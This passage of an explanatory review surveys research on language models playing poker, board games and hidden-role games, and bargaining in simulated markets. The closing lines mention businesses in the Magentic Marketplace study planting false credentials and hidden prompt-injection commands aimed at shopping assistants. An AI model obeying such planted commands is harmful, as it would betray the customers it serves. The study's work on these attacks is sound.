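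The main measure is the average difference between the model's probability and the solver's across the available actions. It averaged 0.211 across eight configurations of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V4. With two actions, that is like answering 71–29 when the solver plays 50–50. The model's most likely action matched the solver's in 57.2% of cases. A mismatch is not always a serious mistake, because all the actions a player mixes in equilibrium have about the same value.

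More reasoning did not reduce the average difference. For GPT-5.5 it was 0.158 at the low reasoning setting and 0.186 at the high one, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 0.235 and 0.268. Reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.4's losses to GTO Wizard AI, so it may help models avoid bad actions without helping them balance good ones. Foster's matching-pennies experiment, where reasoning made some models more predictable, is consistent with this.

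In one example of what the models miss, a player holds a ten and a nine, the shared cards are an eight, a six and a five, and the opponent has just raised. Only a seven would complete a straight. Without help, the model put most of its probability on folding, since the hand looked weak on its own. The solver never folds this hand, but sometimes calls and sometimes raises. If a player always folded such hands, an opponent would know after a seven appeared that the player could not have the best straight.

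Wang and colleagues then tried to turn the solver's strategy into advice by fitting a small decision tree to more than 250 million of its decisions. For each test hand, a program found other hands in the same situation that the solver plays differently, found where the tree separated them from the test hand, and described the contrast in words. This advice lowered the average difference to 0.100 and raised agreement on the most likely action to 76.1%. Giving the models the underlying numbers without the explanation made their answers worse, with an average difference of 0.256.

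In this experiment, the models only had to state probabilities, not choose actions at those rates. Foster found that current models make such choices badly without a source of random numbers.

### Poker between language models

When language models play each other, each can try to adapt to its opponent. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models from early 2026 play 900,000 heads-up hands. Each pair played in blocks of 100 hands, and the models could read the full history of the block, including their opponent's cards in every earlier hand. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair played every block twice, with the seats and cards swapped the second time.

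GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 bb/100 on average, and was the only model to win most of its matches against every opponent. GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9 bb/100. But a model's rank depended heavily on whom it played. Grok 4 came third and won 27.1 bb/100, although it had lost to GTO Wizard AI at nearly the rate of a player who always folds. Gemini 3 Pro lost 15.2 bb/100 here, but it had lost half as much as Grok 4 to GTO Wizard AI, at 30.1 bb/100.

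Grok 4's style may explain part of this. When its opponent opened with a raise, it re-raised 57% of the time, more than any other model. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, so much of its profit came from large wins against a few of them. A near-equilibrium program would not lose chips to constant aggression in the same way. Other differences between the two tests, including the number of chips and the instructions, may also have contributed.

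The results also suggest that language models do not always reveal the strength of their hands by re-raising. GPT-5.2 re-raised 35% of the time in the same situation, far too often to have done so with only the best hands. Gemini 3 Pro re-raised 6% of the time. Models in this experiment had instructions to play the equilibrium by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent, which gave them more reason to vary their play than GTO Wizard's prompt did.

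#### Mixing and memory in *Poker Arena*

In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) seated seven models at one table for 50 tournaments of 20 hands each. Claude Opus 4.6 won 14 tournaments and gained 15,730 chips, four times as many as Grok 4 in second place. Singla and colleagues also scored the models on nine skills, including bluffing, reading opponents and strategic mixing, and Claude's average score ranked only fifth. The chip totals are only a rough guide to skill, because they come from 1,000 hands and are not corrected for luck.

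The mixing score measures entropy, which is higher when a player spreads its choices more evenly over the available actions. Singla and colleagues calculate it separately for each betting round and seat, but they pool different hands. A player who always raises with the stronger half of its hands and always folds the weaker half would therefore get the highest possible entropy for two actions, even though an opponent could infer from each raise that the hand was in the stronger half. A test of equilibrium mixing has to check how a player varies its actions with the same hand.

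The experiment also tested whether memory helps. Each model could keep notes on its opponents during a tournament, and in some sessions it started with notes from an earlier session. Over ten pairs of sessions per model, GPT-5.4's result was about 115 chips per session higher with old notes, while Kimi K2's was 109 lower and Claude's was 43 lower. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show whether models learn anything useful about an opponent from one session to the next.

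Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) ranked 17 models over 20,000 hands at tables of ten. GPT-5.2 came first there too, and both cautious and aggressive models did well. These rankings do not measure how far a model is from unbeatable play, because even an equilibrium strategy can lose on average when there are more than two players.

### Three flaws in the models' reasoning

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the results and written reasoning of eight older models, from Qwen2.5-3B to GPT-4o and o4-mini. The models played Leduc hold'em, the miniature game mentioned earlier, and limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed.

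The language models played against four traditional algorithms. Three were reinforcement-learning programs that, unlike solvers, do not guarantee equilibrium play. The fourth was CFR+, which approaches equilibrium by repeatedly reducing its regret. In the larger game, a neural-network version called Deep CFR took its place. In each 100-game match, the players played 50 deals twice, swapping positions the second time.

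All eight models lost to the equilibrium-based program in both games. In Leduc hold'em, GPT-4o and o4-mini each lost 8 chips over 100 games, while Qwen2.5-3B lost 114. Losses were larger in limit hold'em, where GPT-4o lost 167 chips and GPT-4.1-mini lost 205. Some models beat the other algorithms. In Leduc hold'em, GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 chips from one and 60.5 from another.

Individual results are very noisy because a player can win or lose up to 99 chips in one game of limit hold'em. At limit hold'em, o4-mini won 111 chips from one learning program and lost 105 to another. Every model lost to the equilibrium-based programs, which is better evidence than any single figure.

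Dai and colleagues identified three flaws:

- *Heuristic reasoning.* Models relied on rules of thumb instead of working out ranges and odds.
- *Factual errors.* GPT-4o called a king and a ten weak and preferred to fold, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning.
- *The knowing-doing gap.* Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, and then raised.

They had GPT-4.1-mini score 20 pieces of reasoning from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2. Higher scores are better, and reference examples written in the style of a professional scored 2 throughout. These are the scores for four of the models in Leduc hold'em:

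| Model | Game-theoretic reasoning | Factual accuracy | Action matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 |

The knowing-doing gap was the smallest of the three problems for every model in the table. Even Qwen2.5-3B usually acted on its reasoning, but the facts in that reasoning were nearly always wrong. Larger models made far fewer factual errors, which fits the later finding that GPT-5.3 misread only about 2% of its hands. The samples are small, though, and GPT-4.1-mini graded its own reasoning as well as the other models'.

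### Solvers and expert guides as remedies

Dai and colleagues first tried to remove the flaws through training. They fine-tuned a model on about 5,000 examples that paired a solver's actions with explanations in the style of a professional, then used reinforcement learning to reward actions with low regret according to the solver. The model's explanations began to resemble an expert's, but it still made calculation errors and could not compete with the traditional algorithms.

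Their second approach, ToolPoker, trains a model to consult a solver during the game. A single request returns the recommended action, the chance of winning and the likely ranges, because a model that had to combine several tools over many turns would make more errors. Dai and colleagues report that ToolPoker played better than earlier language-model methods and explained its moves more accurately. But the solver supplies the strategy, while the model requests, follows and explains it. ToolPoker is therefore a practical remedy where a good solver exists, but negotiations and markets rarely have one.

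PokerSkill, which Li and colleagues built in May 2026, uses a guide written by expert players instead. Ordinary code first works out what kind of hand the model has, how the shared cards affect it and what the betting so far implies. It then selects the relevant advice from the guide, which covers about 60 betting situations and 23 classes of hand. Finally, it gives the model a short list of reasonable actions to choose from.

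The list depends on two budgets, one for betting and one for calling:

remaining budget = starting budget − total weight of earlier bets

Strong hands start with larger budgets, and large bets use up more of the budget. For example, a player who pairs the highest shared card and has the best possible side card usually starts with a betting budget of 3 and a calling budget of 4. If the shared cards contain a pair, both budgets fall by 0.5, because the opponent is more likely to have three of a kind. Once the betting budget runs out, the code normally removes betting from the model's list of options. This stops the model from making a series of bets that each look sensible but together risk too much on a medium hand.

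Li and colleagues tested three models against GTO Wizard AI, using at least 5,000 hands for each and the same correction for luck:

| Model | Without the guide (bb/100) | With the guide (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |

The guide cut losses by roughly half or more. Li and colleagues define the ± figures as one standard error in one place and as 95% intervals in another. Even if they are standard errors, which is the more cautious reading, chance is unlikely to explain the gains of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, but it could explain Opus 4.7's.

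Without any language model, the guide lost 13.2 bb/100, the same as GPT-5.5 without the guide. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's judgement adds something to the rules. It probably does, but the comparison exaggerates how much. The version without a model always took the first action on the list, which the code does not order by quality, so a better fixed rule might have lost less.

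The paper's title describes the system as playing at expert level "without Training or Solvers". The system does not use a solver during play, but the experts who wrote the guide had spent years studying solver strategies, and the guide lists how often to play each starting hand. The claim of expert-level play is based largely on the indirect comparison with Slumbot.

PokerSkill addresses expected-value mistakes more directly than predictability. Its code identifies the model's hand and removes poor options, but it supplies no random numbers, so any randomizing between actions still depends on the model.

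## Long games between models: board games, Diplomacy and hidden roles

A hand of poker has at most four rounds of betting, but a game of chess often takes 40 moves on each side. Long games require planning, which means looking ahead through one's own moves and the other players' replies, keeping track of the state of the game and, in team games, sticking to a plan with partners over many turns. Researchers mostly study these games by having models play each other, and they report the results as ratings.

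### What a rating measures

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn wins and losses into one number per player. The Bradley–Terry model does this for a whole set of results at once. It gives each player i a strength γᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A program finds the strengths that best fit the recorded results, usually counting a draw as half a win. On the Elo scale, a player's rating is R = 400 log₁₀ γ, so the same probability becomes

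P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

A player with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of games, and one with a lead of 400 points about 91%.

The predicted result of a game depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction. A rating therefore shows only how a player compares with the others rated, and the top player in a weak group may still play badly.

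The model also represents skill as a single number. Suppose four players play rock-paper-scissors against each other. One always throws rock, one always throws paper, one always throws scissors, and the fourth chooses among the three at random with equal probability. Each of the first three beats one rival, loses to another and breaks even on average with the fourth, so all four get the same rating. The formula then predicts an even match between always-rock and always-paper, although paper wins every round. The ratings also don't show that the fourth player can't be exploited, while the other three are as exploitable as possible.

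### Where the models of early 2025 broke down

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks that start with planning alone and gradually add other players. The lowest level includes 1,280 single-player puzzles in which the model must write a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The model then plays tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess against strong programs, followed by a cooperative card game and finally Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. A model that proposes an illegal move can retry up to ten times, after which it automatically loses.

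OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved 58.6% of the puzzles, and the smaller o1-mini solved 13.2%. Yao and colleagues also averaged the number of steps over all the puzzles, counting unsolved ones as zero, and got 16.09 for o1 and 1.95 for o1-mini. The puzzles o1-mini solved were also shorter. Dividing each average by the share solved gives about 15 steps per solved puzzle for o1-mini, compared with about 27 for o1.

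In tic-tac-toe, a player who makes no mistakes never loses. Against a perfect program, o1 drew 70% of its games and o1-mini 50%. Neither model drew any games of Connect Four or chess.

Yet 83% of o1's moves in Connect Four were among the program's three best. But one bad move can lose a long game. A player with an 83% chance of finding a top-three move each turn has only about a 6% chance of doing so 15 times in a row, and even the third-best move may lose. In chess, 46% of o1's moves were among the top three. The share of top-three moves is also a poor guide to planning, since o1-mini scored slightly higher than o1 in Connect Four.

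The cooperative game was Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints about what to play. With two players, o1 averaged 16.4 out of a possible 25 points, and with five it averaged 14.2.

In Diplomacy, players exchange messages and then submit orders at the same time, so a player can promise support and attack instead. Cicero, a Meta system from 2022, reached human-level play by combining a language model with a separate planning program. The general-purpose models in SPIN-Bench had no such program. Yao and colleagues report that most did poorly at cooperation and negotiation, and that o1's reasoning became less coherent when it dealt with many other players.

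### Board games in late 2026

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a competition site that Google owns, run a public platform called Game Arena where models play each other. It started with chess in 2025 and added Werewolf and poker in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) contrasts the models with Stockfish, a chess engine that evaluates millions of positions a second. The models consider far fewer moves, and their written reasoning relies on familiar ideas such as king safety and pawn structure.

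*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 147,015 matches among 39 models in ten games, with results up to November 2026. The overall rating weights each game equally. Volunteers from a group of 15 AI researchers rated how much planning each game demands on a scale from 0 to 5. Chess scored highest at 4.93, and a word-clue game scored lowest at 1.22.

The table gives ratings for some of the models in four games that scored 4 or more. In Lines of Action, each player tries to join all their pieces into one connected group. Four in a Row is a version of Connect Four. In Dots and Boxes, players take turns drawing lines between dots, and whoever draws the fourth side of a box wins it and must move again. In each game, the weakest of the 39 models is rated 0, so ratings can be compared only within a column.

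| Model | Overall | Chess | Lines of Action | Four in a Row | Dots and Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1,648 | 1,274 | 995 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1,315 | 1,117 | 811 | 907 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1,437 | 1,014 | 693 | 716 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 248 | 693 | 822 | 678 | 579 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 222 | 1,134 | 522 | 345 | 436 |
| o3 | 165 | 931 | 293 | 292 | 112 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 | 50 | 380 | 204 | 379 |

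Models have improved quickly. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a chess rating 1,264 points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. With that gap, the older model should win less than one game in a thousand.

The overall rating hides large differences between games. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first overall and first at chess, where it should beat Fable 5.2 in about 87% of games. At Dots and Boxes it ranks last of all 39 models, and Fable 5.2 should beat it more than 99% of the time. Good play at Dots and Boxes often means giving away a few boxes to gain control of the long chains, and the model may handle such sacrifices badly. But a technical fault in how it submits its moves could produce the same ratings. Plomecka and colleagues also combined the ratings and the researchers' scores into a profile of each model's skills. Carbon ranks at or near the top for planning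 because its results in the other games outweigh its result at Dots and Boxes.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall ratings, 247 and 243, when Plomecka and colleagues first compared them. In checkers and the three other non-chess board games in the table, Opus 5 won 54 matches against Sol, drew 1 and lost 13, but it lost all eight of their chess games. A model's planning ability therefore varies from game to game.

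Longer reasoning may partly explain the pattern. Opus 5 generated 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in the four games it dominated. Sol generated about twice as many as Opus 5 in poker and bargaining, where Sol did better. But Carbon generated more tokens per turn than any other model in Dots and Boxes.

Models' play at checkers and Four in a Row (Connect Four) could be compared exactly with perfect play, which ratings do not allow. Researchers proved in 1988 that the first player can always win at Connect Four, and in 2007 that perfect play at checkers leads to a draw. A model that moves first at Four in a Row and loses has therefore made at least one losing move.

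### Games that last hundreds of turns

In larger games, a model can also fail by missing a slow change. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes a Claude agent playing Civilization, a strategy game that a country can win in several ways, including through diplomacy or culture. By the middle of the game, the agent had the best trade network on the map and was close to a diplomatic victory. But for about a hundred turns, it missed the spread of French culture into other countries' cities. When it recognised the threat, none of its peaceful responses worked. It destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons around turn 305, but France still won.

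This game shows how a player can make many good local decisions and still lose because it stops checking what its rivals are doing. But it is one game, and some of the agent's tools did not work, so it is not evidence of how often models fail this way.

Results from long single-player games are more encouraging. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Chen (2026) tested models on a card game in which players build a deck over a long series of fights, and a poor early choice can make a later fight unwinnable. By November 2026, leading models won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, though a few months earlier they could barely win. Because the game has no opponent that learns, these results show that models plan better, but not that they are harder to exploit.

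In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy game in which each side sees only part of the map, Kimi models and MiMo 2.5 Pro ranked near the bottom because of severe reliability problems. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, but with so few matches, that record is statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 59%.

### Conspiracies in Blood on the Clocktower

Hidden-role games test whether models can carry out a plan together. The members of a small team know who their teammates are and try to stay hidden, which requires keeping their lies consistent over many rounds. A larger team has to work out whom to trust by combining scattered evidence, some of it false.

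For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower at a cost of about $20,000. In this game, an evil team led by a Demon plays against a larger good team. Each player has a role with a special power. Every day the players discuss and vote on whom to execute, and every night the Demon kills someone. Good wins by executing the Demon, and evil wins by killing off the good team first. In each of Patel's games, copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team.

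GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the highest rating. It was about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to winning about 92% of their games:

1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) = 0.92

In one game, Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil. One of its teammates was the Baron, whose power did not require him to stay alive. In a private message, he called himself "expendable" and suggested that the Demon accuse him. The Demon did so, and the good team executed the Baron.

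The Undertaker, a good player who could learn the roles of executed players, then announced that the dead player had been evil. The good team concluded that the Demon was an honest Investigator. The Demon became the most trusted player and survived until the evil team won.

The Undertaker's information was true, but the good team inferred too much from it. A correct accusation is good evidence that the accuser is honest only if evil players rarely accuse their own teammates. Poker players make the same kind of inference when they work out an opponent's range.

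Patel sees the ratings as evidence that models have become much better at long-term coherence, coordination and strategic reasoning within a few months. He also writes that the games show limits in their long-term strategy and reasoning. The ratings don't measure each skill separately, because a team can win by planning well or because its opponents are too easily fooled.

#### An earlier experiment with little teamwork

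Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus showed much less teamwork in an earlier experiment with the same game. Every player was a Claude agent that kept notes and wrote itself five pieces of strategic advice after every night.

The evil players knew who their teammates were but barely used this knowledge. The Demon learns three good roles that nobody holds, which it can pass to its teammates as safe disguises. No Demon shared them until the prompt recommended it. The players then followed the advice but did not extend the idea. The Spy, an evil player who knows everyone's role, never shared that information, even though it was in its notes.

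Players on the good team often accepted false statements about the rules. In one game, a player claimed that a real Investigator always gets accurate information about a role called the Virgin, even when poisoned. No such rule exists. Three teammates repeated the claim almost word for word and voted to execute the player it pointed to. None of them questioned it in their private reasoning. They won because they happened to be right about the target, so the game would count as a success in a win rate despite their mistake.

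In another game, the Demon deliberately misstated a rule. The other players rejected its argument, but their reason was also wrong, and they had copied it from the first player to reply. The models also kept arguing about whether dead players could speak, which the rules allow, until the experimenter renamed them "ghost players".

These observations come from reading a few dozen games, not from a systematic count. The software also differed from Patel's, so the contrast does not measure how much the models themselves improved. It does show that the scheme with the Baron required proposing a sacrifice to a teammate and then building on it, which these older models did not do without prompting.

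### Leaks and tells in Werewolf

In Werewolf, two wolves hide among villagers. Each night the wolves choose a victim, and each day everyone votes to eliminate a suspect. One villager, the Seer, can check a player's role each night. Another, the Witch, can save one victim and poison one player during the game.

Foaster ran a round-robin of Werewolf between seven models, most of them from 2025, with ten matches for each pair. It rated each model separately as a wolf and as a villager, because deceiving others and resisting deception are different skills. GPT-5 came first by a clear margin, and GPT-OSS came last.

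Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, revealed its role by losing track of which players knew what. In one game, the wolves attacked a player called Alice, but the Witch saved her and nobody died. The next day, a Kimi K2 wolf offered a clever analysis of why the wolves had chosen Alice, though only the wolves and the Witch could have known she was the target. Alice noticed, and the wolf then claimed to be the Witch. The claim kept it in the game for a while, but the real Witch eventually poisoned it.

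When Grok 4 played both wolves, the two copies habitually defended each other at once with nearly identical arguments, a pattern opponents could learn to recognise. A village of Qwen3 models detected it, voted out one wolf and poisoned the other. Copies of a model tend to reason alike, which makes coordination easy but can also expose them.

Grok 4 did much better against a village that included GPT-OSS. After the Seer exposed one of Grok 4's wolves, the wolf claimed to be the Seer and accused her of being a wolf. The remaining villager believed the wolf and helped vote out the real Seer. Grok 4's forceful style therefore worked much better against some opponents than others. Foaster picked these episodes as illustrations, so they do not show how common each failure was.

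### Secret Hitler and the cost of poor deception

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compared models with people and simple programs at Secret Hitler. In this game, a liberal majority plays against a hidden fascist minority, one of whom is Hitler. Each round, the players vote on a government, which then chooses a policy in secret. A fascist who passes a fascist policy can therefore claim to have had no other option.

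Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, cast the same vote as expert human players 59.7% of the time. Random voting would match about half the time, since every vote is yes or no. Programs that followed fixed rules matched the experts 86.7% of the time.

Models playing as fascists often revealed information they should have hidden, and their actions tended to hurt their own side. Games were about 40% shorter than games between people, which Bauer attributes to the models' failure to keep up their deception. Asking the models to reason step by step or giving them a memory did not help, and win rates in fascist roles were up to 23.2% lower with these additions. These results come from older models, and in Patel's Clocktower games the best models of late 2026 could keep up a deception for a whole game.

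### Training on social games

If models plan and cooperate badly because they have had little practice, training on such games might help. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025. They trained it on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games, and held out Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon for testing.

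The model first imitated turns from 292 games that stronger models had won. It then trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward that depended mainly on whether its team won. It controlled one player, frozen copies of the earlier version controlled its teammates, and Gemma 3 27B, a larger Google model, controlled the other team. Each update used eight games from each of 36 starting positions, so the main run's 180 updates took about 52,000 games.

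The table shows how often the model's team beat Gemma 3 27B.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Trained games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 updates of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |

Imitation improved the model's play only in the games it was trained on. Reinforcement learning also improved its play in new games, but the last 60 updates undid much of that improvement, even as results in the trained games kept getting better.

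The 54.4% figure is probably too optimistic. He and colleagues chose to highlight the version with 180 updates because it did best in the new games, which makes chance variation look like progress. When they repeated the whole run, the model won 38.1% of the new games after 180 updates, no more than it did without training. Ten runs with a lighter version of the method, all measured at a fixed point, averaged 45.8%, which suggests a real but modest gain.

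#### Better cooperation, narrower deception

The majority team learned to work together. In Werewolf, Seers more often revealed what they had found. All the villagers voted for a wolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15 after imitation, and they won 36 of those 37. The majority team's win rate also rose against Qwen3.8 27B, an opponent the model had not met in training, from 40.8% to 57.2%, about the same gain as against Gemma.

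The hidden team's win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8, so the model had apparently learned to deceive Gemma in particular. It told fewer outright lies and made more false accusations that the game record could not disprove. In this role, the 4-billion-parameter model was in effect a trained exploiter of a model several times its size.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also found that training on the majority side can carry over to new opponents. The trained model won 72% to 96% of games against wolves played by models from several families, including 94% against the much larger Qwen3.7-Max. These results cover only the majority side, so they do not conflict with the finding that deception fails to transfer.

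Too much training also produced rigid play. In Resistance, spies try to sabotage missions by secretly playing a "fail" card. They did so on 98% of missions after 180 updates but only 60% after 240, and their wins fell from 52 to 27 out of 60. Malformed actions rose from 0.6% after imitation to 8.7% in the new games.

Transfer was also limited in a wider test of 17 competitive games. The trained model's rating rose 42 points above that of the version trained only by imitation, to about the level of GPT-4o, but the gain came from hidden-role games. Its performance in simple matrix games and bluffing games did not change significantly, so practice at Werewolf probably does little to fix the failures to randomise that Foster measured.

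### What tournaments miss

A weakness lowers a model's rating only when another player in the tournament exploits it. If every good team trusts whoever makes a correct accusation, but no evil team sacrifices a member to earn that trust, the ratings will not reflect the problem, however many games are played. KataGo's results at Go likewise did not reveal its weaknesses.

The ranking of game-playing agents can change with their opponents. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained specialised agents for a card game with hidden cards, then tested the best 20 against each other and against two open language models. Every agent beat the language models, with win rates from 82.5% to 92.8%, but an agent's rank among its peers did not predict its rank against the language models. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.12 or −0.28 depending on how the peer ranking counted wins. One of these peer rankings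 placed an agent second even though it had lost eleven of its nineteen matches, because it had won the other eight by wide margins.

The software around a model, called its harness, can matter as much as a new version of the model. During 2026, Plomecka and colleagues replaced the harness for eight of the models in Game Arena. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101 rating points overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 95 and Grok 4.3 gained 21. Opus 4.6's gain means that it should win about 64% of matches against itself with the old harness. New opponents had also joined, so the harness may not account for all of these gains, but the ratings of models that kept their old set-up moved by no more than 27 points. Opus 4.6's gain is also larger than the 68-point gap between first-placed Gemini 4 Carbon and third-placed Claude Fable 5.2.

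## Bargaining and markets run by agents

Bargaining in words is much harder to solve exactly than a board game because the agents aren't limited to a fixed list of legal moves. They can propose any price, make promises and give reasons that may be false. Researchers therefore either simplify the bargaining until they can calculate an equilibrium or measure how good a deal each side gets.

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, tests models against rational and adversarial opponents in auctions, markets and public goods games (where each player decides how much to put into a shared pot). It compares their results with the Nash equilibrium. The models conceded too much, gave way to anchoring and pressure, and often left gains unclaimed even in simple games.

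### Anchoring and over-concession

Anchoring is the pull of an early number on later offers, even when that number carries no information. As an invented illustration, suppose a seller would accept as little as $60 for a used bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. The buyer's agent always counters with 70% of the asking price, and the two then split the difference:

price = (ask + 0.7 × ask) / 2 = 0.85 × ask

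If the seller asks $90, the agent offers $63 and they settle at $76.50, which leaves the buyer $23.50 better off. If the seller asks $110, which is above the buyer's $100 limit, the agent offers $77 and they settle at $93.50. The buyer gains only $6.50, although the bicycle and both sides' limits are the same. A seller who knows the agent's habit can therefore raise the final price by $17 by opening $20 higher.

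An agent that concedes too much can lose money even after a sensible opening. Suppose the buyer's agent is offering $63 and the seller is asking $90, and the agent raises its offer by $10 each time the seller comes down by $2. After two rounds the offers are $83 and $86, so any deal between them costs the buyer at least $6.50 more than the original midpoint of $76.50.

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues saw anchoring among models of the GPT-4 and Claude 2 generation in NegotiationArena, their 2024 test of bargaining between models. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) repeated that test with newer frontier models and found that opening offers still strongly predicted the final agreements. Each model also settled into its own strategy instead of all converging on one good one. A high asking price can be a sign of high costs, so a link between opening and final prices is not always a mistake. To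 isolate anchoring, a test has to change the opening offer while keeping both sides' limits and information the same.

More capable models seem to bargain better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses a supply-chain game in which rational players would agree within two rounds whenever trade benefits both. More capable models captured more of the available gains and were less likely to sign contracts that lost them money. *TERMS-Bench*, which tested 13 agents in 2026, found that frontier models almost always closed a deal but differed considerably in how much they gained from it. How often an agent reaches a deal is therefore a poor measure of its skill, since it could do so every time by accepting whatever it is offered.

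Knowing what the other side wants does not reliably help agents get better deals. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (May 2026), agents told about their partner's preferences used the information accurately and early in their reasoning, but often did no better. GPT-4 shows a similar gap between belief and action in the Battle of the Sexes.

### Magentic Marketplace

In a market, a buyer has to find and compare sellers as well as bargain with them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulates this whole process with assistant agents that represent customers and service agents that represent businesses. An assistant searches a directory, messages the businesses it chooses, receives proposals with items and prices, and pays for one. At the start, the assistant doesn't know the businesses' prices or amenities, and the businesses don't know the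 customer's budget.

The main experiments covered Mexican restaurants and building contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want one to three dishes and a restaurant with live music or parking. The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. If those items cost $20 on average, an $18 order that meets every requirement is worth $40 − $18 = $22 to the customer, while a $15 order from a restaurant without the right amenities is worth −$15.

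The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. When the researchers gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. Results were worse when assistants had to write their own searches, but the commercial models still did better than a simple rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores amenities.

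When the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, total customer utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not do better.

### When the fastest reply wins

Bansal and colleagues think one reason for this decline is that the assistants tended to accept the first proposal they received. A longer list makes it more likely that a poor match replies first. Across the models, assistants chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first every time in some conditions. The researchers report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but in their mildest case, GPT-4.1 with contractors, the ratio was 4.5, with the first proposal chosen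 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

Order in the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first, second and third of three identical businesses almost equally often, unlike the models in matrix games that favoured the first-listed action. Only the small Qwen3-4B had a severe bias, choosing the third-listed restaurant 57.1% of the time. Models therefore seem to favour the first proposal because they accept it before others arrive, and a platform might weaken this preference by delivering proposals together.

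A made-up example shows how the bias moves competition from quality to speed. Two restaurants each spend $10 to prepare an order. One charges $18 and always replies first, while the other charges $16. Assistants take the first proposal nine times in ten. Out of 100 customers, the fast restaurant gets 90 and earns $720, while the cheaper one gets 10 and earns $60. If the cheaper restaurant cuts its price to $14, it still gets 10 customers and earns only $40. If it keeps its price at $16 and speeds up enough to reply first half the time, it gets 50 customers and earns $300. The fast restaurant can raise its price as long as assistants keep accepting its proposals.

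How much customers lose by taking the first proposal depends on what the businesses do. When proposals are equally good, customers lose nothing and save time. Like a frequency mistake in poker, the habit causes large losses only once others exploit it, here by replying quickly with worse offers. No agent in the simulated market learned from past sales, so the experiment measured the bias but not the full losses it could cause.

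### Persuasion and false credentials

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put misleading text in their descriptions. The text included false awards and certificates, invented customer reviews, alarming claims about competitors, and hidden commands meant to override the assistant's instructions (prompt injection).

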